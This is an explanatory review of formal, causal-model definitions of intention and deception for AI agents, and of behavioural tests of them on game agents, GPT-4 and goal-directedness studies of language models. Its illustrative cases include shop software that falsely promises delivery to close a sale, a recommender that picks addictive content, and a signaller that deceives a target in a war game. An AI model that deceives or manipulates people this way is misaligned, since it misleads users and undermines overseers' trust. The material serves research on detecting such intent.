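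In the last row, the helpful policy earns 1 with nothing fixed, so the smallest set that satisfies the inequality is empty and the recommender intends nothing. Ward and colleagues do not discuss this case, but it follows from their third condition. The result is misleading if the question is whether the recommender was trying to make people watch, but it makes sense if the question is why the recommender chose addictive content *instead of* helpful content, since wanting people to watch does not explain that choice. Whenever an agent overlooks a better option, it intends nothing by comparison with that option.

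### Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition

Reference sets come from an earlier definition in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). The paper illustrates the choice of reference set with someone who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. The salary is worth 5 to him, impressing her is worth 3, and working is worth -1, for a total of 7. A second job pays the same but would please his parents instead, which is worth 2, for a total of 6. Taking no job is worth 0.

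If the alternative is no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress his girlfriend, since neither alone would make up for the 7 he gives up. If the alternative is the second job, he intends only to impress her, because he would earn the money either way.

If both alternatives are in the reference set, the two definitions disagree. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare the actual choice with the best alternative each time they fix an outcome. Fixing only the girlfriend's good opinion makes the second job worth 9, which is enough to match the actual choice, so the salary does not count as intended. Ward and colleagues require only one alternative that meets all their conditions. Read literally, their third condition refers to that same alternative, so the comparison with no job still shows that he intended to earn the money. On this reading, enlarging the reference set can add intentions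 but never remove them. Adding the helpful policy to the recommender's reference set would therefore remove no intentions as long as the set also contains a worse policy, whereas under the older definition it would remove them all.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest including in the reference set the default action, often doing nothing, and sometimes what society regards as the right action. In one of their cases, someone saves George rather than both Tom and Jim, because saving the pair would ruin the rescuer's new shoes. He values each life at 10 and the shoes at 10.5, and the effort of a rescue subtracts 1, so saving George is worth 9 and saving the pair 8.5. Compared with doing nothing, he intended to save George. The reference set must include saving Tom and Jim to show that he also intended to spare his shoes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that people may disagree about the right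 choice.

Their definition has two steps. First, an agent intends to *affect* a variable if fixing it, possibly along with others, would make an alternative just as good. This is close to the definition of Ward and colleagues, except that it fixes variables in all settings at once. Second, the agent intends to *bring about* a particular value if it intends to affect the variable, the value is possible given the action, and no other possible value would be better for the agent. The second step handles cases like that of a surgeon whose patient dies in a risky cancer operation, where the surgeon intended to affect whether the patient lived but did not intend the death.

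Ward and colleagues find two faults in the second step. Suppose one viewer in ten falls asleep with the app running, whatever the recommender shows, and the recommender earns 3 from a sleeping viewer instead of 1 because the app plays all night. Sleep is then the best value of the variable for what the viewer does, and the recommender intends to affect that variable. The older definition therefore implies that the recommender intends viewers to fall asleep, although it has no influence over whether they do. It also implies that the recommender does not intend them to watch while awake, although that is the reason for its policy. Fixing outcomes separately in each setting removes both faults, because guaranteeing sleep to viewers who would sleep anyway changes nothing.

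Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had already seen that requiring an intended outcome to be the best one is awkward when chance is involved. They note that someone who buys a lottery ticket "hopes" to win the top prize rather than intends to, and might be happy with any large prize.

### Causes and paths

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an *actual cause* of that outcome in the agent's own model. They take this notion from Halpern. Roughly, a decision is an actual cause of an outcome if both occurred and a different decision would have led to a different outcome, possibly with some other variables held at their actual values. Holding variables fixed matters when a backup would have produced the same outcome. Suppose Suzy breaks a bottle with a rock, and Billy would have broken it with his own if she had not thrown. If we hold fixed that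 Billy did not throw, the bottle would have stayed whole without Suzy's throw, so her throw is an actual cause.

Their proof relies on the third condition. They argue that if the alternative policy led to the same outcome in some setting, fixing the outcome there would make no difference, and that setting would drop out. They infer that an agent never intends an outcome that would be the same whatever policy it followed.

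A variant of a well-known case from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt shows that this inference is too strong. Jones can poison Smith, and he knows that if he does not, a man called Black will talk him into shooting Smith. Smith's death adds 10 to Jones's utility, poisoning subtracts 1 and shooting subtracts 3. Poisoning gives Jones a total of 9, and refraining, which leads to the shooting, gives him 7. In the model, the shooting is a consequence of refraining, not a further decision.

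- If we fix only the absence of a shooting, refraining leaves Smith alive and is worth 0.
- If we fix only Smith's death, Jones still ends up shooting, and refraining is worth 7.
- If we fix both, refraining is worth 10, which is more than 9.

The pair is the smallest set that works, and it includes Smith's death. Jones therefore intends the death, even though Smith dies whatever Jones does. The theorem still holds in this example, because if we hold fixed that Jones does not shoot, refraining would have saved Smith. The verdict also seems right, since few people would excuse Jones just because Smith was going to die anyway.

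An agent can intend an outcome only if the graph has a directed path from the agent's decision through the outcome to one of its payoffs. No arrow leads from Alice's car to Bob's payoff, so Bob cannot have intended to destroy the car, whatever the equations and probabilities. If a graph does have such a path, the agent intends the outcome under some equations and probabilities, but not necessarily under all of them.

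In the shop example, the path runs from the false reply through the customer's belief and the purchase to the payoff. If the customer would believe in delivery by Friday whatever the software wrote, a truthful reply would also lead to the sale. The software therefore intends the false belief as a means to the sale. It does not intend the customer to spend the weekend without heating, because the cold house does not affect the payoff.

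Everitt and colleagues had found the same graphical condition for what they call an *instrumental control incentive*. An agent has this incentive over a variable if, under every optimal policy, the agent's expected payoff would change if that variable alone responded as though the agent had made some other decision. If Bob lit the fire but the insurer reacted as though he had not, his payoff would be −4 instead of 6, so he has an instrumental control incentive over the payment.

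In a particular model, an agent can still have an incentive over a variable without intending to influence it. This is because an incentive depends on what optimal policies could gain or lose through the variable, while an intention depends on why the agent chose the policy it actually follows. The recommender has an incentive over watching under all its optimal policies, because some other content would lose it viewers. But when the helpful policy is the only alternative considered, the recommender does not intend to make anyone watch.

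### The agent's own picture of the world

Louis was on his way to kill his uncle when he accidentally ran over a pedestrian who turned out to be his uncle. The definition applies the test to Louis's subjective model, which has no arrow from the pedestrian's death to his payoff, so he did not intend the death. If the test were applied to the objective model instead, he would count as having intended to kill his uncle with the car, provided that model includes a payoff for the uncle's death.

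Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reach the same verdict for a different reason. They count an action as intentional only if the agent had an alternative and the action had the highest expected payoff. Given what he believed, Louis would have preferred not to hit anyone, so he did not even intend to run over the pedestrian. Ward and colleagues define only the intention *with which* an agent acts, not what makes an action intentional. The modeller therefore has to judge whether losing control of a car is a decision.

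Under English law, intention also depends on what the person believed. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) describes a man who plants a fake bomb that undercover officers sold him as real. His intention is the same as if the bomb could explode. The Criminal Attempts Act 1981 allows courts to convict people of attempting the impossible.

### Ashton's requirements

Ashton uses criminal law to derive a list of requirements for any definition of intent. Ward and colleagues check their definition against seven of them. The 2021 version of Ashton's paper lists twelve, including the requirement that the agent was free to choose another action.

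| Requirement | How the definition of Ward and colleagues fares |
|---|---|
| The agent foresees that its action can cause the result. | Met, since the decision must cause the result in the agent's own model. |
| The result need not be likely. | Met, since a setting with a small probability can count. |
| The agent's beliefs determine what it foresees. | Met if the model represents those beliefs. |
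| Intention does not depend on success. | Met, with an extra step. |
| An agent that intends an end also intends the necessary means. | Met in their examples, such as a robot that buys beans in order to make coffee. |
| Foreseen side effects can count as indirectly intended. | Not met. |
| To intend a future result, the agent must be committed to the actions that will bring it about. | Met if following a policy counts as commitment. |

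The fourth row needs an extra step because the definition applies to the value a variable takes in a given setting. Suppose Bob's insurer pays only half the time. Burning the garage is worth 5 − 4 = 1, and leaving it alone would be worth 5 if Bob were guaranteed the money in only the settings where the insurer pays. He therefore intends the payment in those settings. If the insurer actually refuses, there is no payment to classify as intended. To say that Bob still meant to collect, one has to find another setting that he considered possible and in which he would have collected intentionally.

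Defining intention separately for each setting helps with conditional intentions. In Holloway v. United States, a carjacker argued that he had no intention to kill, because he threatened to kill drivers only if they refused to hand over their keys. The Supreme Court rejected this defence. Under the setting-by-setting definition, an agent whose policy includes killing drivers who refuse can intend to kill in exactly the settings where drivers refuse. Ashton warns that if deploying a program with a fixed policy counts as committing it to future actions, a program that would commit a crime in some rare circumstance could already be guilty of an attempt as soon as it is released.

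### Foreseen side effects

The requirement the definition does not meet matters most in law. In a standard example from the Law Commission for England and Wales, a man puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. He does not want the passengers to die, but he knows they will if the bomb goes off. An English jury may find that he intended the deaths if they were virtually certain and he knew it. Lawyers call this *oblique* intent, as opposed to direct intent, where the result is an aim or a means.

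Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, applies Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition to a plane owner who bombs the plane for the insurance, killing the passengers. The insurance is worth 100 to the owner, an alternative shopping trip is worth 1, and the passengers' deaths are worth some negative amount k. If k is above −99, planting the bomb is the better choice. If the insurance payment were certain whatever the owner did, the owner would go shopping instead. If only the deaths were certain, the owner would still plant the bomb, which would be worth 100 + k, compared with 1 + k for shopping. The owner therefore intends the payment but not the deaths. Ward and colleagues' definition gives the same result, and they state that they aim to capture only direct intent.

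Ashton's remedy is to add a definition of oblique intent. An agent that directly intends one outcome obliquely intends another if that other outcome is nearly certain, meaning its probability is above some threshold, given either the action or the action's success. The success condition covers cases such as an unreliable bomb. If the bomb has only a 1.5 per cent chance of going off, deaths are unlikely, but they are certain if the owner's plan works.

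This addition does not depend on what the agent wants, which may make it easier to apply in court, but it covers a wide range of outcomes. Ashton notes that the bomber would also obliquely intend not to go shopping. The shop's software would obliquely intend the customer's cold weekend if its model included that outcome as a near certainty.

### Objections and rival accounts

Ashton raises another difficulty with both definitions. Testing whether the bomber intended the insurance payment requires a value for a payment without an explosion, even though no insurer would pay in that case. Bob's example likewise requires a value for being paid for a garage that is still standing. Payoffs for such impossible combinations are hard to check against what an agent has done.

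An example in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's paper shows a different weakness. Studying lowers a student's utility by 1 but leads to good grades, which are worth 10. The grades lead to a job worth another 10, so studying is worth 19 in total. If she were sure of the job but not the grades, not studying would be worth only 10, and she would still study. If she were sure of the grades, the job would follow, and not studying would be worth 20. Being sure of the grades is therefore enough to make her stop studying, so by the rule of the smallest set she does not intend to get the job, although she wants it as much as the grades.

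Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner report this result for their own definition, and the same calculation gives the same result for Ward and colleagues' definition. The proposed fix is to add a variable for the student's sense of accomplishment, which depends on her grades and is assigned the value of 10 that they had. Accomplishment and the job then form a smallest set of their own, and she intends both. The fix works, but it changes which outcomes count as intended by describing the same student in more detail. Merging variables can also change which outcomes count as intended.

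Some rival accounts of intention start from planning. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) restates Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's 1990 definition of intention as "choice with commitment". Under this definition, an agent keeps track of whether its attempts succeed, and it need not intend the side effects it expects. The definition therefore gives the same result as Ward and colleagues' for Alice's car, but it centres on persistence over time, while theirs centres on a single choice of policy. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner object that Cohen and Levesque's logic cannot represent payoffs or counterfactuals.

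*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) also draws on the planning tradition, but defines intention in Markov decision processes, which model repeated choices where each action affects the state the agent faces next. It describes agreement on a formal definition of intention as an open problem.

Others question whether intent is a fact about the agent at all. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that courts infer, impute and sometimes invent intent to allocate blame and manage risk, and have never treated it as a simple report of someone's inner state. If so, a comparison of payoffs could inform a legal judgment about software without settling it.

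*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts Ward and colleagues' definition but applies it to a system's design, so an outcome counts as intentional if causing it is the reason for the system's architecture. This changes whose reasons matter. The engineers who built the shop's software may never have thought about false promises, even though the policy it learned depends on customers believing them.

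A trained system may also lack the model of the world that the definition requires. *Model-free* reinforcement learning rewards a system for successful actions without giving it any model of their consequences. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that such a system might still satisfy the legal philosopher Antony Duff's account of intent, on which someone intends a result if they want it, believe that an action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. Reward could stand in for wanting, and a learned tendency to choose whatever produces the result for belief. But the paper concedes that this may stretch the idea of belief too far, since the system cannot know whether the result is possible. Ward and colleagues face the same problem with any system whose beliefs nobody can inspect, and they offer a second definition based only on how behaviour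 changes when an outcome is guaranteed.

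## Inferring intention from the behaviour of trained systems

Researchers can't simply inspect a large neural network's weights to find out what it believes or how much it values each outcome. Ward and colleagues' second definition therefore replaces the comparison of payoffs with an experiment in which the experimenter guarantees an outcome, lets the system know, and checks whether it still acts the same way. If Bob would spare his garage when the insurance money was guaranteed, but would still destroy it when the loss of Alice's car was guaranteed, an observer could infer that he intended to get the money without knowing how much he values the money, the garage or the car.

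### The behavioural definition

The experimenter treats the system as a function Γ, called a *policy oracle*. It takes an intervention and returns the policy the system would follow if it knew of the intervention. Without any intervention, the system follows the policy π = Γ(M), where M is the model of its environment. The system behaviourally intends the values that a group of variables O takes in setting e if

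Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M_fix)

In M_fix, a set of variables that includes O takes the values it would have had under π, in certain settings that include e. As in the subjective definition, no smaller set of variables or settings may produce the change. Unlike in that definition, M does not need a payoff variable. The experimenter also does not have to choose a reference set, because the system shows which alternative it prefers by switching to it.

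By this definition, a very broad range of systems can have intentions, because a system only has to adapt when someone fixes an outcome. Ward and colleagues accept this, and consider the definition more appropriate the better a payoff-maximising model fits the system.

### When the two definitions agree

Ward and colleagues prove that behavioural and subjective intention coincide under two conditions:

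1. The system is *robustly optimal*, meaning that under every intervention it follows a policy with the highest possible expected payoff.
2. It follows a policy instead of the alternative only if that policy earns strictly more. The alternative acts as a default, to which the system returns when it has nothing to gain by leaving it.

The proof uses the fact that fixing outcomes at the values they have under π makes no difference to an agent that follows π. If an optimal agent switches to another policy once the outcomes are fixed, that policy must earn at least as much as π, which is what the subjective definition requires. Conversely, if another policy earns at least as much as π once the outcomes are fixed, an optimal agent switches to it, either because it earns more or, in a tie, because of the second condition.

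The video recommender example shows why ties matter. Suppose the recommender's default is to show everyone comedy, but it shows everyone addictive content instead. If viewers who like drama were certain to watch, both policies would earn 1, so an optimal recommender could keep showing addictive content and the experimenter would see no change. Under the second condition, the recommender returns to comedy, which reveals that it intended those viewers to watch.

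The published proof compares payoffs but does not check that the smallest sets are the same under both definitions. These sets can differ when the agent has several alternatives. In the earlier example, the man with two job offers would switch to the second job if his girlfriend would be impressed either way, but would stay in the first if the salary alone were guaranteed. Under the behavioural definition, he intends only to impress her, while the subjective definition, read literally, also counts the salary. The two definitions agree if he has only one alternative, or if one looks for the smallest set across all alternatives at once.

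### Two agents in a video game

The first demonstration uses CoinRun, a two-dimensional game in which the player must collect a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. The player starts at the left end of each level, and the coin is normally at the right end. In 2022 experiments by Lauro Langosco di Langosco, Rohin Shah and others, an agent trained on these levels learned to run to the right end and ignored the coin when it was anywhere else. An agent trained with coins in varied places learned to collect them wherever they were.

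Ward and colleagues consider what happens when the experimenters put the coin directly in front of each agent. The first agent still runs to the end of the level, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it did not intend to get the coin. The second agent no longer heads for the end, so they conclude that it did intend to get the coin.

Strictly, the result for the first agent shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason on its own. Alice, who donated to charity for three reasons, would still have donated if only one of the benefits had been certain. To rule out such cases, the experimenter would have to fix the coin together with every other combination of outcomes, which Ward and colleagues call infeasible. Putting a coin in front of an agent also makes the coin easy to get, but not certain. The experiments are still informative because they distinguish two agents that would look equally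 interested in coins if the coin were always at the right end.

### Conversations with GPT-4

Ward and colleagues also test GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. They describe a situation in the prompt, add a sentence that guarantees some outcome, and check whether the meaning of the reply changes. Changing the prompt takes the place of the intervention, although one could also say that a trained model applies one fixed policy to different inputs.

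In one conversation, a user who may be having a heart attack asks whether to chew an aspirin. GPT-4 tells the user to call the emergency number and not to self-treat. When the user adds that an ambulance is already on the way, GPT-4 recommends the aspirin, unless the user is allergic. Ward and colleagues take this change as evidence that the first reply was intended to make the user seek medical help.

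In the next test, they instruct GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". When the user asks what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hints at a long yellow fruit. If the user suggests a banana, it agrees and stops hinting. If the user suggests an apple, it continues to hint at a yellow fruit that monkeys love. The apple case is a useful control because it shows that mentioning any fruit is not enough to end the hints.

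In the last version, GPT-4 also learns that the user will say "banana" only after saying "monkey", and has to write out its reasoning. It first tries to get the user to say "monkey", then "banana". Ward and colleagues conclude that it intended the first word as a means to the second.

These are single illustrative conversations with a 2023 model, and the authors themselves judged whether the replies differed in meaning. Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, so distinguishing a change of policy from chance would require many repetitions. If GPT-4 recommended aspirin in half of all conversations regardless of the ambulance, the reported pair of replies would still occur a quarter of the time. The heart attack conversation also lacks a control like the apple, such as a version where the user adds an equally reassuring fact unrelated to medical help.

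### A change with several explanations

In another conversation, a user asks GPT-4 to translate a foreign text that contains instructions for making a dangerous item, and GPT-4 translates it. When the user adds that they already know how to make the item, and names it, GPT-4 refuses. On a naive reading, the definition implies that GPT-4 translated the text in order to teach the user how to make the item.

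Ward and colleagues offer two readings of GPT-4's behaviour. On the first, GPT-4 did not recognise what the instructions were for until the user named their purpose. Like Louis, who did not know that the pedestrian was his uncle, it caused a result that its model of the situation did not include, so it did not intend that result. On the second, GPT-4 understood the text from the start, but the added sentence changed how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm, so it may have intended to instruct the user.

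Besides guaranteeing an outcome, the added sentence changes the system's model of the world on the first reading and its goals on the second, but the theorem assumes that both stay the same. An experimenter could separate these effects by naming the dangerous item without claiming to know how to make it. If GPT-4 still refuses, the refusal is due to the name and not to the user's supposed knowledge.

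The direction of the change is also odd. If GPT-4 had intended to teach the user, the user's prior knowledge would have made the translation pointless but given GPT-4 no reason to refuse. The definition counts any change of policy, even one that makes no sense as a response to having achieved the supposed goal.

### Recovering an agent's model of the world

The test is easier to interpret if the experimenter and the system share a causal model. Ward and colleagues argue that this is approximately true of GPT-4, because it adapts well to a wide range of tasks. They rely on a theorem from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024). An agent's *regret* is the amount by which its expected payoff falls short of the best possible. The theorem states that if an agent has low regret under a sufficiently large set of changes to its environment, one can reconstruct an approximate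 causal model of that environment from the agent's policies alone.

The method is to find the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent bets on whether it will rain, earns 1 if it is right, and knows that the probability of rain is 0.7. The experimenter tells the agent that she will leave the weather alone with probability r and otherwise make it dry. The probability of rain is then 0.7r, so an optimal agent bets on rain only if r is above 0.5/0.7, or about 0.714. If the experimenter sees the agent switch at this value, she can divide 0.5 by it to recover the 0.7. She can also find out which variables affect which by repeating this while changing other variables.

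A nearly optimal agent may switch slightly too early or too late. With a regret of up to 0.02, the observer's estimate in this example would lie between 0.686 and 0.714. Richens and Everitt prove that the error grows in proportion to regret when regret is small, and confirm in simulations of 1,000 random environments that the reconstruction becomes less accurate as regret increases.

This theorem does not directly apply to intention. An agent can intend only outcomes that it believes it can influence, but the theorem covers only tasks in which the agent's decision does not affect the environment, such as betting on the weather. Richens and Everitt expect that they could extend the result, since the restriction mainly simplifies the proofs. The related paper *General agents contain world models* (2025) shows that the extension must depend on the kind of agent, because an optimal agent that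 looks only one step ahead need not learn how its actions change the state of the world.

### Predicting behaviour without intervening

An observer who sees the agent in only one environment learns much less. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. It knows exactly how each treatment works for its present patients, whose blood pressure is either high or low. The question is which treatment it would choose if another drug fixed every patient's blood pressure at one of these values. The AI could have either of two causal models that fit all the observations:

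| Share of patients who do well | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Present patients, in both models | 40% | 60% |
| Blood pressure fixed, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Blood pressure fixed, second model | 80% | 40% |

The AI would choose B if it had the first model and A if it had the second. The models can differ because only two-fifths of patients naturally have the blood pressure in question. Treatment B works for all of them and A for half, which contributes 0.2 to B's advantage across the whole population. Nobody has observed how the remaining three-fifths would respond at that blood pressure, and their responses could shift B's advantage by up to 0.6 either way. B's advantage in the AI's model can therefore be anything from −0.4 to 0.8.

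This range applies if the AI wants what its designers measure. The bounds widen to −0.64 and 0.82 if it has instead learned its own idea of health, which agrees with the measurement in at least 90 per cent of the cases measured as healthy. If nothing is known about how the two are related, the AI's behaviour does not narrow the range at all.

Bellot and colleagues also consider whether an AI "intends" to be fair, meaning that in the AI's own model, a person's outcome would be the same if they belonged to another group. They prove that the AI's behaviour in a single environment can never show whether it does, because any observations are compatible with both a perfectly fair model of the world and a very unfair one.

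These results do not conflict with the theorem of Richens and Everitt, which requires knowing the agent's policies under a large set of changes, but they limit what an experimenter can conclude from a few tests. If experimenters guarantee a sale in a simulated shop, they can see how the software responds there, but they need further assumptions to infer what the software would intend with real customers.

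### Measuring degrees of goal-directedness

The equivalence theorem requires perfect optimality, but real systems are only approximately optimal. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how well they can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given payoff. They consider models of an agent that pursues the payoff with varying reliability and is otherwise as random as possible, then pick the model that best fits the system's choices. The score is the average logarithm of the probability this model assigns to those choices, minus the same average for random guessing.

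Suppose a mouse that can see some cheese moves towards it with probability 0.8 and away from it with probability 0.2. The best model uses the same probabilities, so the score is

0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 − log 0.5 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores log 2, or 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to occur by chance.

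The recommender example shows that a high score does not identify the agent's reasons. For each viewer, two of the three kinds of content earn the full payoff, so the best model gives each of those two a probability of 1/2, compared with 1/3 for random guessing. The helpful and manipulative policies therefore both score log(3/2), or 0.41. This measure can help decide whether it is reasonable to treat a system as pursuing watch time, but the experimenter still has to intervene to find out which effects the system intends.

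MacDermott and colleagues test the measure in a small grid world where an agent has to reach a goal without being blown off a cliff. The score falls as they make the agent act at random more often. It also falls when they enlarge the goal, since success is then weaker evidence of deliberate effort. They warn that the score depends heavily on which variables one measures. For example, every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so scoring a language model on the text it produces would be uninformative.

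Failure can also mean that a system lacks the ability to reach its goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate ability from effort with the following score:

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but every measurement contains an error. A separate task, in which the model only has to estimate a block's height, shows how accurately it can measure. Suppose that random towers average 15 cm, that a model this accurate could build towers averaging 17 cm, and that the model's towers average 16.5 cm. Its score is then 0.75.

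The study tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs per task for each of three, four and five blocks. No model was fully goal-directed on the tower task, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. All eight models took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, noted that it should probably measure them again, and continued without doing so. Encouraging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

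The models may also have been pursuing another goal, such as a short answer, which training often rewards. A model that builds a poor tower could then be close to optimal if its payoff includes brevity. The experiments took place in March and April 2025, so they are weak evidence about newer models.

### Whether current models meet the conditions

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence. The researchers ask GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI, to find its way through grids shown as text, some of which contain a key. They change what the key is good for and observe whether the model still collects it. This gives the experiment the right form for a test of intention, although they did not design it as one.

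| Grid | Use of the key | Runs in which the model collects it |
|---|---|---|
| A locked door blocks the way | Opens the door | 100% |
| The same kind of grid without a door | None | 17% |
| Two equally short paths, one with a key on it | None | 67.3% |

The drop from 100 to 17 per cent is good evidence that the model usually collects the key in order to open the door. But a useless key still affects its moves. In the grids without a door, 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. In the last row, an agent indifferent between the paths would collect the key about half the time. The key also seems to hurt performance somewhat there, since the model reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of runs with the key and 75.5 per cent without it.

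This model does not meet the theorem's first condition, because it sometimes takes detours that gain it nothing. It also makes more mistakes as the grids become larger and more crowded with obstacles. It is doubtful that the model meets the second condition either, because an object that adds nothing to the payoff affects which of two equally good paths it takes. The models in the tower experiment failed the first condition in a different way, by underusing their abilities. Neither study tested the most capable models of 2026, which may come closer, but even they would have to be optimal under *every* intervention to satisfy the theorem exactly.

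When the conditions hold only approximately, the test can miss a real intention, because a system may carry on out of habit after someone has guaranteed what it wanted. It can also detect a false one, because a system may change course over an irrelevant detail. According to Arghal and colleagues, *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that behavioural measures also work poorly with vague goals, uncertainty and multiple agents. Arghal and colleagues therefore examined the model's internal activity as well. They could decode from it a rough map of the grid, including the model's own position and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. Such evidence could help to decide between the two readings of the translation case by showing whether GPT-4 had recognised the dangerous item before the user named it.

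Experimenters can also reduce errors with repetition and controls. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) show that one can run experiments on the causes of language models' behaviour at scale, although their aim is to evaluate explanations of that behaviour, not to identify intentions. For the shop's software, one could compare many conversations in which the customer has already paid and cannot cancel with many in which the customer is still deciding. A third group, in which the customer mentions having paid for something unrelated, would show whether mentioning payment is enough to change the reply. If the false promise of delivery by Friday disappeared only in the first group, that would be fairly strong evidence that the software made it to close the sale.

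## Defining deception and testing a policy for it

An experiment might show that the shop's software promises delivery by Friday in order to close the sale. This would establish the software's intention, but deception also depends on what the software and the customer believe. According to the philosopher Thomas Carson, deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to have a false belief that the deceiver does not hold. A lie that nobody believes is therefore not deception, and neither is an honest mistake. Someone can also deceive by saying only true things, or without saying anything.

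*Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) turns this formula into conditions that can be checked in a game. Its lead author, Francis Rhys Ward, also led the work on intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, which appeared a year later. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* summarises a review of 18 earlier papers on deceptive algorithms in games, 39 per cent of which gave no formal definition of deception.

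### Belief as acceptance

To determine what an agent believes, Ward and colleagues compare what it does with what it would do if it could observe whether a proposition φ is true. A proposition is any statement about the values of variables, such as "the heater will arrive by Friday". The agent believes φ if

1. it acts as though it knew that φ is true, and
2. it would have acted differently if it had known that φ is false.

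Let D(e) be the agent's decision in setting e, and let D_true(e) and D_false(e) be the decisions it would make after observing that φ is true or false. The agent then believes φ in setting e if

D(e) = D_true(e) and D(e) ≠ D_false(e)

The modeller finds the two hypothetical decisions by adding an information link from φ to the decision and letting the agent choose its policy again.

Philosophers call acting in this way *acceptance* and distinguish it from ordinary belief. For example, a hiker may think the ice on a lake will probably hold, but walk around the lake because falling in would be fatal. She does what she would do if she knew the ice was too thin, and she would have crossed if she had known it was safe. By the definition, she believes the ice is too thin, even though she thinks it will probably hold.

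Ward and colleagues argue that acceptance is the notion that matters when agents have incentives to influence each other's behaviour. Someone who wants to keep the hiker off the ice has succeeded once she walks round the lake, however likely she thinks the ice is to hold. The second condition ensures that the belief affects behaviour, so that an observer can infer it.

An agent S, the signaller, then deceives an agent T, the target, about φ if

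1. S intends to bring about T's decision,
2. T believes φ, and φ is false, and
3. S does not believe φ.

The deceiver intends to affect the target's decision, not its belief, which is not a variable in the game. The 2023 paper adapts Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention. *The Reasons that Agents Act* later gave a definition that fixes outcomes separately for each setting, and using it instead sometimes changes who counts as a deceiver.

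### The war game

The main example is a war game between a signaller and a target. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1, and only the signaller knows which. It defends or retreats, and the target sees this action before deciding whether to attack. The target earns 1 for attacking a weak signaller or not attacking a strong one, and 0 otherwise. The signaller earns 2 if the target does not attack. It also earns 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

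In one Nash equilibrium, the signaller always defends and the target attacks only if the signaller retreats. When the signaller defends, the target earns 0.9 on average by not attacking and would earn 0.1 by attacking. The table compares always defending with an honest policy, holding the target's policy fixed.

| Signaller's policy | Payoff if strong | Payoff if weak | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
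| Always defend | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 2.9 |
| Honest: defend if strong, retreat if weak | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 2.8 |
| Honest, with a guarantee that the target spares a weak signaller | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 3.0 |

The signaller gives up 0.1 by being honest. If the target were certain not to attack a weak signaller, honesty would be the better policy. Guaranteeing that the target would not attack a strong signaller would change nothing, because it already does not attack an honest signaller that defends. So the signaller intends the target not to attack, but only when the signaller is weak.

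The target never attacks in this equilibrium. It would also hold back if it knew the signaller was strong, and it would attack if it knew the signaller was weak. It therefore always believes that the signaller is strong, and this belief is false one time in ten. The signaller does not share the belief, since it would defend regardless of what it knew about its type. When the signaller is weak, all three conditions hold, so it deceives the target.

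Because both types defend, the target learns nothing from seeing the signaller defend. The target would also hold back without any signal, since nine signallers in ten are strong. By defending, a weak signaller only avoids the retreat that would have revealed its weakness. Carson's formula requires the deceiver to cause the false belief, but the formal condition only requires the target to have one. The causal link comes entirely from the signaller's intention, which depends on a comparison with honesty, not with silence.

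The game has another equilibrium, which Ward and colleagues do not discuss. The signaller always retreats, and the target attacks only a signaller that defends. The target is again wrong about every weak signaller. Always retreating gives the signaller an expected utility of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.1. Honesty would give it 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2, because the target would attack a strong signaller that defended. Guaranteeing that a strong signaller is not attacked would raise the expected utility of honesty to 3.0, but the same guarantee for a weak signaller would change nothing. If outcomes are fixed separately for each setting, the signaller therefore intends to avoid an attack only when it is strong. The target's belief is true in that setting, so the signaller never deceives it. This seems right, because a weak signaller that retreats is doing exactly what an honest one would do. Under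 the 2023 paper's notion of intention, which does not distinguish between settings, the weak signaller would count as a deceiver here too.

### Misleading without deceiving

Two further examples show what the conditions exclude. In one, a submarine signals the location of a minefield to another submarine, but the message arrives garbled and the receiver comes to believe that the mines are somewhere else. The sender knows where the mines are, so it does not share this false belief. Ward and colleagues say that this is not deception because the sender did not intend the false belief. The formal condition refers to the receiver's decision, so applying it requires assuming that the sender wants the receiver to stay safe. The sender then intends a safe course, which is the best possible outcome, and not the dangerous course that the receiver takes. The result is the same if outcomes are fixed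 setting by setting, because guaranteeing a dangerous course could never make another message more attractive to the sender.

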